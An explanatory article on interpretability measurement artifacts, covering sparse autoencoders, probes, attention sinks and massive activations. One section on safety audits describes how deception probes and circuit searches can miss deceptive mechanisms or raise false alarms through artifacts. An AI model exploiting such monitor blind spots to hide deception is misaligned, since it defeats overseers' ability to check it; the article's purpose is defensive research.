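# Separating measurement artifacts from real structure in language model interpretability

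## What is a measurement artifact in language model interpretability?

Interpretability is the study of how a trained AI model arrives at its outputs, often by measuring its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. A measurement artifact is a feature of such a measurement that comes from something other than what the researcher's claim is about. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler parts, on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B. By the usual score, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance in the activations. But almost all of that variance lay along a single direction, and the autoencoders left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained.

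Someone who saw only the first number would conclude that the tool had captured nearly everything in the model at that point. The number is correct, but people read it as a measure of how well the tool captures the model's content, when it mostly measures how well the tool copies one dominant direction.

### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers add special tokens that mark structure and carry no text content: a beginning-of-sequence token (BOS) at the start, padding that brings short texts up to a common length, and markers that show where a user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. A chat model's chat template specifies how these markers are arranged in its input.

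Each token has a vector, a list of several thousand numbers (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B), and every layer of the model adds something to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h′ is the stream after attention has added its part. Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. Because every step is an addition, the stream at any layer equals the initial token vector plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. That is why researchers hope to take it apart again.

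An attention block contains many heads that work in parallel. In each head, every position has a query and a key, and the head scores how well a query matches each key. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their total, so the resulting weights are positive and sum to one. The weights determine how much each position contributes to the update. Because they must sum to one, the head has to distribute the full weight even when no token matches the query well. Much of the excess goes to attention sinks, which are tokens, usually the first, that receive a large share of attention whatever their meaning. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first token gets the largest weight in 98% of the heads in LLaMA and other widely used models.

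A normalization step rescales the residual stream vector before each block reads it. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm skips the mean and divides by the root mean square. Either way, the block receives a vector of roughly standard size, so a tool that reads the raw stream can report differences in length that never reach the block.

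### The main tools

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to read a property from activations. They label a set of prompts, record the activations, fit the probe and test it on new prompts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a successful probe shows only a correlation, and that the model may not use the information.

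A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds each activation vector from a few active directions, called features, chosen from a large dictionary. Delisle and Tan allowed 64 active features per token, from a dictionary with four times as many features as the vector has dimensions. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations to change its behavior. A common method subtracts the average activations on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set, then adds the difference to the activations while the model generates text. Barez and colleagues illustrate steering with a medical chatbot that drops its advice to go to hospital as soon as the patient objects. Their steering vector comes from pairs of statements in which one holds firm and the other gives way.

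Ablation removes or replaces a component and measures how much the output changes. Patching is a form of ablation in which the replacement value comes from another prompt. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher copies an activation from a prompt about the capital of Italy into the model as it processes the same prompt about France, then checks whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome.

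Attribution to output logits measures how much a component raises or lowers the model's logits, which are its raw scores for each possible next token. The logit lens applies the model's final output matrix to an intermediate vector, as if the model stopped there. Direct logit attribution does the same with the output of a single component. Both measure only the direct effect on the output, not effects that pass through later layers.

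### What can go wrong along the pipeline

A reported finding depends on the prompts, the recorded activations, and several rounds of choices after that. The format of the prompts limits what researchers can find. Sharkey and colleagues describe work in which SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them. Format can also create a finding. For example, if all the deceptive prompts in a dataset are longer than the honest ones, a probe can separate them by length.

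Researchers also have to choose which token to read. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) looks for where a model distinguishes short-term from long-term choices. The last token of every prompt was the same newline, added by the chat template. A probe on that newline still reached about 93% accuracy because attention had carried some of the signal forward, and that accuracy alone would have raised few suspicions. On the last token of the choice itself, accuracy rose to 99.2%, and the length of the steering vector increased from 2.62 to 30.30.

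Reading content tokens isn't a safe general rule either. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), reading the template tokens between the user's turn and the assistant's worked better for Gemma-3-27B than averaging over the task's tokens. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studies whether models represent the difference between a test and real use. Reading the last token worked for five models there but gave near-chance results in most layers of a sixth, Nemotron3-49B, so the researchers also averaged the probe's score over all tokens for that model. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) says that each rule of thumb for positions "encodes a prior about where a signal is decodable".

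How activations are recorded can have large effects on a measurement. When Delisle and Tan left out the first position in Llama-3.1-8B, the share of variance along the dominant direction fell from 97% to 3%, but the same exclusion in Qwen-2.5-7B left it at 99.7%. Numeric precision matters too. Many models run in bfloat16, a compact number format in which neighbouring values near 10,000 are 64 apart, so a small contribution to a channel that already holds 10,000 is lost to rounding. Artifacts can also come from simple mistakes. Delisle and Tan's code counted feature firings over 106,496 activations but divided by 100,000, which inflated the average by about 6.5% until they corrected it.

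Rescaling the activations changes the score even when the tool stays the same. For one SAE that OpenAI released for GPT-2, the unexplained fraction outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the overall unexplained fraction when measured on the original activations, and 1.03 times after normalization. Both ratios are correct, so anyone who quotes one has to say whether it applies to the original or the normalized activations.

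Fitting a probe can produce artifacts because activation vectors have so many dimensions. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can perfectly separate 4,097 prompts under any labelling, even a random one, unless the points all lie on one hyperplane. Accuracy on so few training prompts is therefore not evidence of real structure. The evaluation-awareness researchers built their direction from only 16 pairs of prompts, but their result is informative because they tested it on four separate datasets. SAE features can also depend on the random weights from which training starts. Delisle and Tan cite an earlier comparison of runs on Llama-3-8B with identical data, in which only 30% of the features recurred from one run to another.

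Researchers also usually try more than one layer or position, so they have to choose which result to use. Suppose they fit probes at 48 layers and 4 positions, test each on 100 prompts split evenly between two classes, and there is no signal anywhere. A single probe will score 50%, give or take 5 points. The best of the 192 will score about 64% on average if the probes are independent (neighbouring layers aren't, so the real inflation would be smaller). Fixing the layer in advance avoids this but can miss the effect. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), steering worked considerably better at the middle layer than at later ones for one fine-tuned model, and the trend reversed for another. Researchers can avoid both problems with held-out selection, choosing the layer on one set of data and scoring it on another.

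Finally, errors can enter when researchers interpret a finding. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on BERT, an older language model, in which people gave very different meanings to the same direction depending on which dataset the example texts came from. They also say that treating hypotheses as conclusions has been "regrettably" common in the field, and that papers on circuits (the sets of components behind a behaviour) rarely show the explanations that researchers tried and dropped. Careful work can have this problem too. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which one team explained the algorithm that small networks learn for a class of algebra problems, a second team found that explanation incomplete and offered another, and a third team then showed that both were incomplete.

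### An artifact relative to a claim

Scientists commonly use "artifact" to mean an experimental result that does not reflect the phenomenon under study, a sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* (2004) also records. Deciding whether a particular result is an artifact is harder. The anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen watched two synthetic biologists argue with reviewers for months about whether their main result was one. She looked for a standard definition in the philosophy of science, found none, and then wrote one with the philosopher Carl Craver.

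*Distinguishing scientific results from experimental artifacts* (Moore, 2022) defines artifacts in both causal and pragmatic terms. An artifact arises when a deviant process disrupts the regular link between what researchers observe and what they want to learn about. The definition is also pragmatic because what counts as deviant depends on what the researchers want to learn. For instance, kidney stones make an ultrasound image sparkle. An anatomist discounts the sparkles because they aren't in the kidney, but a doctor looking for stones uses them as evidence.

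The same is true of attention sinks. The 98% figure is good evidence that most heads put their largest weight on the first token, but it is an artifact when used as evidence that the first token matters most to the meaning of the text.

Once a researcher has stated a claim, whether a feature of the result is an artifact is a factual question. The test is whether the feature would still appear if the thing the claim is about were absent. The attention sink would, because the first token draws attention weight regardless of its meaning. The test can't be applied to a vague claim such as "the model represents deception," which can mean that a probe can detect the property, that the model uses it, or that the model is deceiving someone.

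### Where artifacts come from

Some artifacts come from real mechanisms in the model other than the one a claim is about. Functional MRI (fMRI) has a similar problem. It tracks changes in blood flow and oxygen that follow neural activity, but blood also moves with each heartbeat. Kuldavletova, Mauboussin and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal and spatial characterization of physiological noise in rs-fMRI*, scanned a single slice of the brain every 125 milliseconds in nine people and averaged the signal over about 420 heartbeats at a time. The overall signal rose and fell with the pulse, and breathing changed it even more. The pulse signal is real, but it is an artifact when the claim is about thought and evidence when the claim is about blood vessels. Delli Pizzi, Gambi and colleagues (2024), in *BOLD cardiorespiratory pulsatility in the brain*, review work in which the pulse in healthy-looking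 white matter grows with age and is even stronger in patients with small vessel disease.

Attention sinks and massive activations (extreme values that a few channels take at a few tokens) are part of how a language model runs. They mislead only when someone interprets them as content.

Other artifacts are distortions that the tool adds. Specialists in fMRI distinguish these from the body's own effects. *Physiological Noise in Brainstem fMRI*, for example, excludes scanner faults such as ghosting and drift from its definition of physiological noise. The heartbeat is a bodily effect, but the scan can also distort its signal. A conventional scan samples the brain about once every two seconds, which Delli Pizzi and colleagues note is too slow to follow a pulse. At that rate, the timing of the scan makes a heartbeat of 66 beats per minute appear as a wave with one cycle every ten seconds, which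 overlaps with the slow rhythms that neural activity produces. In interpretability, an SAE can likewise rebuild activations out of features that the original model doesn't use, and an ablation can push a model into states it never reaches in normal operation.

The remaining artifacts come from chance or selection, such as the 64% score of the best probe among 192 useless ones. They can occur even when the model and the tool are both working normally.

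These causes need different remedies. More data shrinks the effects of chance, but it makes a sink or a ten-second pulse look more certain. A more accurate tool removes distortions, but it records the sink more accurately too. Subtracting the effects of real mechanisms is also risky. Kuldavletova and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that the choice of method for cleaning fMRI data can completely change, or even invert, the conclusions about neural activity.

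### What changes when the claim is about safety

Most wrong findings about a language model waste some researchers' time. A safety audit, an examination meant to support a claim about whether a model is safe, can be wrong in two directions, and both have more serious consequences.

A measurement artifact can lead researchers to find a mechanism that isn't there. Barez and colleagues point out that when a probe flags deceptive reasoning, researchers still need targeted interventions to find out whether it is a false alarm. A developer who skips that step might retrain a sound model. Worse, the developer might use the probe to monitor for deception when it actually responds to prompt length, and then assume the model isn't being deceptive whenever the probe raises no flag.

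The other error is to report that a dangerous mechanism is absent when it exists. Behavioural tests can reveal a capability but can't prove that a model lacks one, which is one of the main reasons Barez and colleagues give for looking inside the model. So auditors most want interpretability to show that a capability is absent, and artifacts can easily undermine that claim. An auditor who read only the last token of Nemotron3-49B in its later layers might have concluded that the model doesn't distinguish tests from real use. A team might examine the 1,000 SAE features that look most relevant to malice and miss a harmless-sounding one that contributes to deception. Or it might find no deception circuit in the SAE's simplified copy of the model, when the original computes the same output in a different way.

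Barez and colleagues imagine an audit that covers 30% of a model's computations and finds no deception circuit. This is weak evidence that the model has none. Suppose the auditor initially thought there was a 10% chance that such a circuit existed, and that it was equally likely to be anywhere in the model. Suppose also that the search was certain to detect the circuit if it was in the examined part. Finding nothing then lowers the chance only to about 7%. If an artifact could hide a circuit in the examined part, finding nothing should lower the chance even less, and the auditor could not tell from the result alone whether an artifact had hidden one. Barez and colleagues recommend that auditors state what share of the model they examined and word their claims to match.

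The two errors also need different checks. Running the same pipeline on a null model, a system known to lack the structure in question, shows how readily the pipeline finds structure that isn't there. This test doesn't show what the pipeline misses, so researchers also have to plant a known signal in the model or the data and see whether the pipeline recovers it.

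## Why do language models develop attention sinks and massive activations?

Attention sinks and massive activations usually fall on the same tokens, most often the first. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) counted a model as having massive activations if its largest activation exceeded 100 and was at least 1,000 times the median. By this definition, 17 of the 18 models had massive activations when the input began with a BOS token.

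### How a massive activation forms

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations, which they call spikes, through Llama and Qwen models. They counted each layer's attention step and MLP (or feed-forward) step as separate blocks, which gives Llama 2 7B 64 blocks and Qwen3 8B 72. In Llama 2 7B, spikes appear at block 4, the MLP of the second layer, and disappear at block 62. In Qwen3 8B, they appear at block 14, and blocks 70 and 72 remove them.

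An MLP can produce such large values because it multiplies two functions of its input. In these models it computes two linear functions of the normalized vector x, passes one of them through a smooth curve called SiLU, multiplies the results entry by entry and applies an output matrix. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, and Sun and colleagues found that it barely alters the values for spike tokens. For those tokens, each output channel is therefore close to a quadratic function of x. In the few channels that spike, a single direction s dominates that function:

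output in channel k ≈ λₖ (s · x)²

Here s · x measures how far x points along s, and λₖ is an unusually large constant for the channel. Doubling s · x quadruples the output. The spiking channels share nearly the same s, so they spike together, and the constants λₖ set the relative sizes of their spikes. Most tokens barely point along s, so they produce no spike.

The residual stream then carries the spike forward through the middle of the network, where blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same channels. Near the end, one or a few blocks cancel the spike by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign, and the token's activations return to the normal range.

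*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also describes massive activations that emerge abruptly in one layer, but Owen and colleagues saw them grow in several steps in Falcon-2-11B. Massive activations can form even without an MLP. When Sun and colleagues trained a model with only attention blocks, its largest activation still reached 637, compared with 3,818 in the standard design.

Attention sinks and massive activations usually form at the first token because of the causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. At other positions, attention averages many different vectors, and *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that this averaging shrinks the result. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with no BOS token,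 the attention output had an average length of 0.87 at the first position and 0.59 at a position 64 tokens later. MLPs in the first two layers amplify this difference, giving the first token a very long vector that points in almost the same direction for every text.

Almost any token produces a spike when it comes first. Sun and colleagues tested every token in the vocabulary at the first position, and 99.65% of Llama 2 7B's 32,000 tokens produced a spike there, as did 99.93% of Qwen3 8B's. The exceptions were mostly rare characters that had received little training. Periods and newlines sometimes spike later in a text because they attend mainly to themselves in the early layers, which leaves them nearly as isolated as a first token.

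### What normalization does to a spike

Suppose a token has 4,096 channels, with a spike of 1,000 in one and plus or minus 1 in the rest. RMSNorm divides every entry by the root mean square, about 15.7, which leaves the spike at about 63.9 and every other entry at about 0.064 in size. In an ordinary token with every channel at plus or minus 1, the root mean square is 1 and the entries keep their size. The spike therefore shrinks every other entry in its vector about sixteenfold.

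Now take a second token with the same spike but the opposite sign in each of the other 4,095 channels. Without the spike channel, the two vectors would point in exactly opposite directions. With it, their cosine similarity is 0.992, where 1 means the same direction. The block that reads them receives almost the same input, although the tokens differ in every channel but one. Sun and colleagues measured this in Llama 2 7B, where the vectors of different spike tokens varied before block 4 and had similarities close to 1 afterwards. (The same effect distorts similarity scores and sparse autoencoders.)

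A bigger spike barely changes the normalized value, which would be 63.97 for a spike of 2,000 and can never exceed 64, the square root of the number of channels. Sun and colleagues saw the same saturation in training. Switching off weight decay, which normally keeps a model's weights small, raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 but did not strengthen the sinks.

### How attention heads use the constant vector

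A head computes each token's key by multiplying the token's normalized vector by a matrix, so if the vector is nearly the same in every prompt, the key is too. Sun and colleagues found that the keys of spike tokens usually occupy only one or two of the dimensions available to a head. In some heads, typical queries lie closer to this fixed key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, and those heads develop a sink.

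Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token's key in LLaMA3-8B was shorter than other keys. This should have lowered its attention scores, but the key made such a small angle with the queries that its scores were higher. The first token's value vector, the content that a head copies when it attends to a token, was also very short. The head therefore gives most of its attention to a token that contributes almost nothing to the output.

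The sink acts as a default, taking most of a head's attention when no other token strongly matches the query. Suppose the sink scores 8 and 100 other tokens score 0. Softmax gives the sink about 97% of the weight, and the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. If one of the other tokens scores 12 instead, that token gets 98% of the weight and the head passes on its content.

GPT-2 also develops attention sinks, but through a different mechanism. It adds a learned vector for each position to the token vectors, and a learned constant, or bias, to the queries. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that the first layer's MLP turns the first position's vector into massive activations, which the key matrix aligns with the query bias. Every query therefore favours the first position. When they replaced the first position's vector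 with the second's, average attention to the first token fell from 56.3% to 1.7%. Deleting the first token's embedding instead left it at 56.1%. Many newer models develop sinks without a query bias or learned position vectors, so a fix that works in one architecture may fail in another.

### What are sinks for?

Gu and colleagues tested whether sinks arise because softmax weights must sum to one. They trained small Llama-style models, with about 60 million parameters outside the embeddings, and measured the share of heads that gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. The share was 18.18% with softmax. It fell to 0.44% with a sigmoid function, which scores each token independently, and the validation loss (the average prediction error on new text) improved slightly, from 3.73 to 3.70. When they kept the sigmoid but made the weights sum to one again, the share rose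 to 30.24%.

This is strong evidence because the last run restores only the constraint. The effect also held in 1-billion-parameter models, where switching to sigmoid cut the share of sink heads from 45.11% to 2.46% and raised the loss from 3.07 to 3.10.

In another experiment, Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero. The sinks moved to the extra key in 73.34% of heads and vanished from the first token. When they gave the extra key a large value instead, sinks returned to the first token. Heads apparently need a position they can attend to without adding much to their output.

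The constraint explains why spare attention has to go somewhere, but not why heads have spare attention. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) proposes that sinks prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer mixes information from different tokens, and over many layers this can make the tokens' vectors too similar to tell apart. A head that attends to a sink avoids adding to the mixing. Gu and colleagues' results also fit this account, since a sigmoid head can avoid mixing without a sink by giving every token a low score.

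Context length is a better test, because longer texts give a model more to mix. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* reports stronger sinks after training on longer contexts. Sun and colleagues got a different result when they trained 7-billion-parameter models and varied which positions counted towards the training loss. Raising the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 tokens left the share of sink heads between 42% and 46%. Excluding short contexts had a much larger effect, as the share fell to 13.0% when only positions from 1,024 onwards counted and to 1.2% when only those from 2,048 onwards did. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads predict from nearby words while ignoring distant ones.

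That conclusion needs some caution because part of the drop may reflect the length of the test sequences. Sun and colleagues measured sinks only on 64-token sequences, and the models with the lowest figures had never been trained to predict at those positions. The two accounts also agree on the main point, that a sink lets a head leave a token's vector mostly unchanged.

### Do sinks need massive activations?

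In a trained Llama model, the spike produces the constant vector, which attracts the attention. Sun and colleagues argue that this link is a by-product of the common design, which normalizes the input to each block but doesn't limit what the block adds to the residual stream. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with one change at a time. Perplexity in the table is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

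| Design | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, RMSNorm before each block | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Second RMSNorm after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Dynamic Tanh in place of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Loss on positions 1,024 to 4,096 only | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Dynamic Tanh squashes each channel separately, so a spike in one channel can't shrink the others. The model using it still developed sinks, in more heads than before, but its largest activation was 25 times smaller. The model in the last row has a very large spike but few sinks, so neither effect strictly requires the other.

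It is less clear whether models can perform as well without spikes. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that large values are useful because a model can raise one channel to turn down all the others through RMSNorm, much as a sink turns down a head through softmax. When they used Dynamic Tanh in a 2-billion-parameter model, the loss rose by 0.259, or about 30% higher perplexity, and training failed at higher learning rates. Training also failed when they capped activations at 100. When they gave the model learned gates to rescale activations directly, the gap in loss to a comparable model with RMSNorm shrank to 0.018.

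Owen and colleagues got a result between these two. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, Dynamic Tanh reduced the largest activation from 1,416 to 47 and average task accuracy from 50.3% to 49.9%, but only after they tuned the scale of the initial weights. The three teams used different model sizes and training settings, and how much removing spikes hurts performance seems to depend on such details. Sun and colleagues have shown that a model can perform well without spikes, but this doesn't show that the spikes in existing models are useless.

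RMSNorm discards a vector's overall length, which raises the question of why training produces spikes at all. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen and Yao, 2026) proposes an explanation based on gradients, the signals that adjust a model's weights during training. Gradients flow backwards along the attention weights, so a token that receives attention from every later position also accumulates gradients from those positions. RMSNorm scales gradients down roughly in proportion to the length of its input vector. In the example with 4,096 channels, a spike of 1,000 would cut them about sixteenfold. On this view, a spike protects the sink token from the gradients it accumulates.

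Chen and Yao tested the idea with a small change that weakens the gradients passing through short value vectors. In models with about 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters, the sinks stayed and the massive activations shrank, as they had predicted. This suggests that sinks lead to massive activations, the reverse of the usual explanation, but both can be true, since sinks may encourage spikes during training while spikes sustain sinks in the finished model. The model with a spike of 38,470 and few sinks is harder to explain this way, though the short test sequences may have missed some of its sinks.

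### How the pattern varies between models

How much massive activations depend on the BOS token varies a great deal between models. Owen and colleagues found clear massive activations in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B when they included BOS, but none when they left it out. Gemma-3 models had them either way, though they were much smaller without BOS. All the Gemma models predicted text worse without BOS.

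The attention sink in Llama-3.1-8B hardly depends on the BOS token. When Peng and colleagues removed the token, the share of heads with a sink on the first position fell only from 93.69% to 89.40%, with almost all of the loss in the first two layers. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, removing BOS cut the share from 87.45% to 1.87%. They attribute this to Mistral's training, in which each token could attend only to a limited window of earlier text. The first position was often outside that window, so by their account the model never learned to identify it without BOS.

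Training data can have a similar effect. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* reports on models trained with BOS always at the start of the text. Removing BOS after training eliminated the sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so a researcher who forgets BOS when recording activations from such a model is studying a model that barely works. Models trained without BOS formed a slightly weaker sink on whatever token came first.

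Sinks can also form away from the first position. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped BOS with the sixteenth token and found sinks at both positions, so the token and the position each contribute. Gu and colleagues moved the sink to the second token just by replacing the first two tokens of every training text with random ones. Owen and colleagues found massive activations on ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold" in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B, so a list of special tokens and punctuation won't catch every case.

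Models also differ in how much they rely on these values. Owen and colleagues set massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appeared and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
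| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |

Size and family don't explain the differences, and Owen and colleagues found no clear predictor of them. The worst-affected models tended to have spikes that rose quickly, stayed level and fell quickly, but there were exceptions.

Zeroing a few values in Llama or Mistral destroys the model's performance. But when Owen and colleagues replaced those values with their averages over other texts, perplexity did not change in either model. The models depend on these values, but the values are nearly the same for every text, so they can't carry much information about any particular one. Someone who ran only the zeroing ablation could easily conclude that they did.

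### Designs with few or no sinks

If attention sinks let a head turn off its output, a model with another way to do this shouldn't need them. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by gate values between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token. Average attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. The models also improved, with perplexity falling from 6.03 to 5.76 in a 15-billion-parameter model.

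Sun and colleagues repeated the test and added a control. A gate that responded to the current token cut the share of sink heads from 46.0% to 6.4%, while a learned gate with a fixed setting cut it only to 41.3%. Removing most sinks therefore takes a gate that varies with the input, not just extra parameters. This suggests that sinks provide the same input-dependent gating in ordinary models.

The gate also needs a separate score for each attention head. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that when all heads shared one gate score, massive activations shrank but 30.1% of attention stayed on the first token. It also cautions that the original evidence covers only texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

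Another approach adds a dedicated token to absorb spare attention. Researchers who work on image models call such tokens registers. Gu and colleagues put a learned token before every training text. It became the sink in 74.12% of heads, while the first real token was the sink in none, and the loss barely changed. The massive activations also moved to the learned token, so this design keeps the sink but makes it easy to find and exclude.

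Building the sink into the softmax can go further. Each head in OpenAI's GPT-OSS adds a learned number to the softmax denominator, which takes up spare attention without belonging to any token. Qiu and colleagues found neither attention sinks nor massive activations on the model's real tokens. Giving each head an extra learned key and value is less reliable. When Owen and colleagues tried that in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the largest activation stayed high, at 1,512, and attention returned to the BOS token after the sixth layer.

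Even models without ordinary sinks can have very uneven activations. Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, and its largest activation in Qiu and colleagues' tests was only 38.5, but channel 1,572 was consistently larger than the rest across tokens. They found such channels, which they call residual sinks, in all four large models they examined, including GPT-OSS. Because these channels are large across tokens, leaving out the first token doesn't remove their effect.

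### Reading a sink as evidence

If a head puts 90% of its attention on the first token, it is probably contributing little on that input. The sink is much weaker evidence about the token itself. When Gu and colleagues fed LLaMA3-8B sequences of random tokens, 91.23% of heads still had a sink on the first token, compared with 99.02% for natural text.

Repeating a single token through the whole input made the sink vanish in Llama and Mistral models. Every position then had the same vector, including the massive activations, and attention spread across the positions. GPT2-XL still had sinks in 62.28% of its heads, as expected, because it gives each position its own learned vector. In both cases, attention depended on whether one vector stood out from the others, regardless of which token it belonged to.

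A sink token can carry information about the input, however. *BOS Summary* (2026) changed how vision-language models process a prompt so that the BOS vector depended on the input. BOS then drew less attention, and the models performed better. The freed attention went mostly to the image in Gemma models and to the question and instructions in Qwen3-VL. Researchers who routinely discard the first token would lose real content from a model modified this way.

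## How do extreme activations distort what interpretability tools report?

Many interpretability scores depend on how much activations vary, so a few very large values can dominate these scores. Suppose a vector has 4,096 channels, and 4,095 of them have a variance of 1. The last channel is about 1 on most tokens but reaches 1,000 on one token in a hundred. Its variance is about 9,900, which is about 70% of the total variance.

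The first principal component (PC1) of a set of vectors is the direction along which they vary most. Delisle and Tan measured PC1 in the middle layers of ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and it accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. In Pythia-1.4B, a token's position along PC1 correlated with the length of its vector at above 0.999, so PC1 mostly reflects vector length.

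Training creates this pattern. In Pythia-160M, PC1's share rose from 5% in the token embeddings to 93% a few layers later, then fell to 6% after the final normalization. In three untrained copies with random weights, it stayed between about 4% and 5% at every layer.

### The most important features are the least reproducible

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs, which allow a fixed number of active features per token, on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. For most models they trained five SAEs on the same data with different random seeds. They measured a feature's importance by setting it to zero in the SAE's reconstruction and recording how much worse the model then predicted the next token. They counted a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the direction of a feature from another run.

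In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. Four other models gave similar results, with 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 unmatched on average. This is the opposite of the expected pattern, since the model and its data should constrain important features more tightly and make them recur more often than others.

The problem is limited to the very top of the ranking. Among GPT-2's 300 most important features, 60% recurred, compared with 47% for the whole dictionary. But researchers often pick features from the top of such rankings, for example when tracing circuits.

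### Many ways to rebuild one direction

This happens because a TopK SAE limits how many features are active but not how strongly. Suppose an activation is 100 units long and lies entirely along PC1. An SAE can reconstruct it with one feature along PC1 at strength 100. It can also use two features, one 60 degrees to each side of PC1, both at strength 100. Each then contributes 50 units along PC1 and about 87 units sideways, and the sideways parts cancel.

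Both solutions are exact and fit easily within a limit of 64 features. Another training run could use a sideways direction perpendicular to the first one. The two runs' features would then have a cosine similarity of only 0.25, so none of them would match. Delisle and Tan proved that an isolated direction has infinitely many exact solutions of this kind. They call the partly aligned features tiles.

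Tiles also look more important than they are. Removing one of the two features in the example makes the reconstruction wrong by 50 units along PC1 and 87 units sideways, a total error of 100 units. Removing both also gives an error of 100 units, all of it along PC1, because the sideways parts cancel. At angles wider than 60 degrees from PC1, removing one feature causes a larger error than removing both.

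The SAEs fit this description. Each had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its active features, and at most 2.6% of the tiles recurred in another run. Features with almost no alignment to PC1 recurred at the normal rate. Five of the ten SAEs also had one or two features that pointed almost exactly along PC1, and these recurred every time.

Delisle and Tan tested the cancellation directly in Qwen-2.5-7B. When they removed the top 50 features one at a time, the sideways parts alone reproduced 92% of the damage. When they removed all 50 together, the sideways parts raised the loss by 1.98 and the PC1 parts raised it by 4.43. The two-feature example predicts this, since removing the features together also removes most of the imbalance between them.

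How much this matters depends on the type of ablation. Delisle and Tan also replaced each feature's value with another of its own nonzero values, only on tokens where the feature was active. With no other change, GPT-2's top 50 features then recurred 83% of the time, so most of the problem in GPT-2 came from setting features to zero. In Pythia-1.4B, the top 50 still recurred only 27.5% of the time.

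### A test of the explanation

If the SAE's freedom to choose strengths causes the problem, a penalty on total strength should reduce it. In the example, the two tiles have a total strength of 200 and a single aligned feature has 100, so the penalty favours the single feature. Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to the SAE's training loss for GPT-2. The share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active features and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

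Older SAEs, which use a strength penalty instead of a fixed limit, gave a similar result. Between 95% and 100% of their top 50 features recurred in all eight models that Delisle and Tan compared.

This is good evidence that the training objective causes the instability, but the results don't fully match the two-feature example. The penalty should have replaced the tiles with one aligned feature. Instead, the number of partly aligned features in GPT-2 grew from 65 to about 1,307, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. The main change was that different runs now found the same partly aligned features.

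The penalty's effect also depends on the training setup. In a separate GPT-2 experiment, the same penalty left a median of only 53 active features, and the SAE explained none of the variance outside PC1.

In another test, training started with one feature already pointing along PC1. The median number of tiles fell from 65 to one, and the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 5.5% to 68%. But the error outside PC1 also rose, from 14.9% to 16.5%.

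### What the usual score hides

Researchers usually judge an SAE by its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. Any error vector splits into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, and by Pythagoras's theorem their squared lengths add up to the total. If w is PC1's share of the variance, dividing by the total variance gives

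FVU(total) = w × FVU(PC1) + (1 − w) × FVU(content)

FVU(content) is the error outside PC1 divided by the variance outside PC1. SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and

FVU(total) ≈ (1 − w) × FVU(content)

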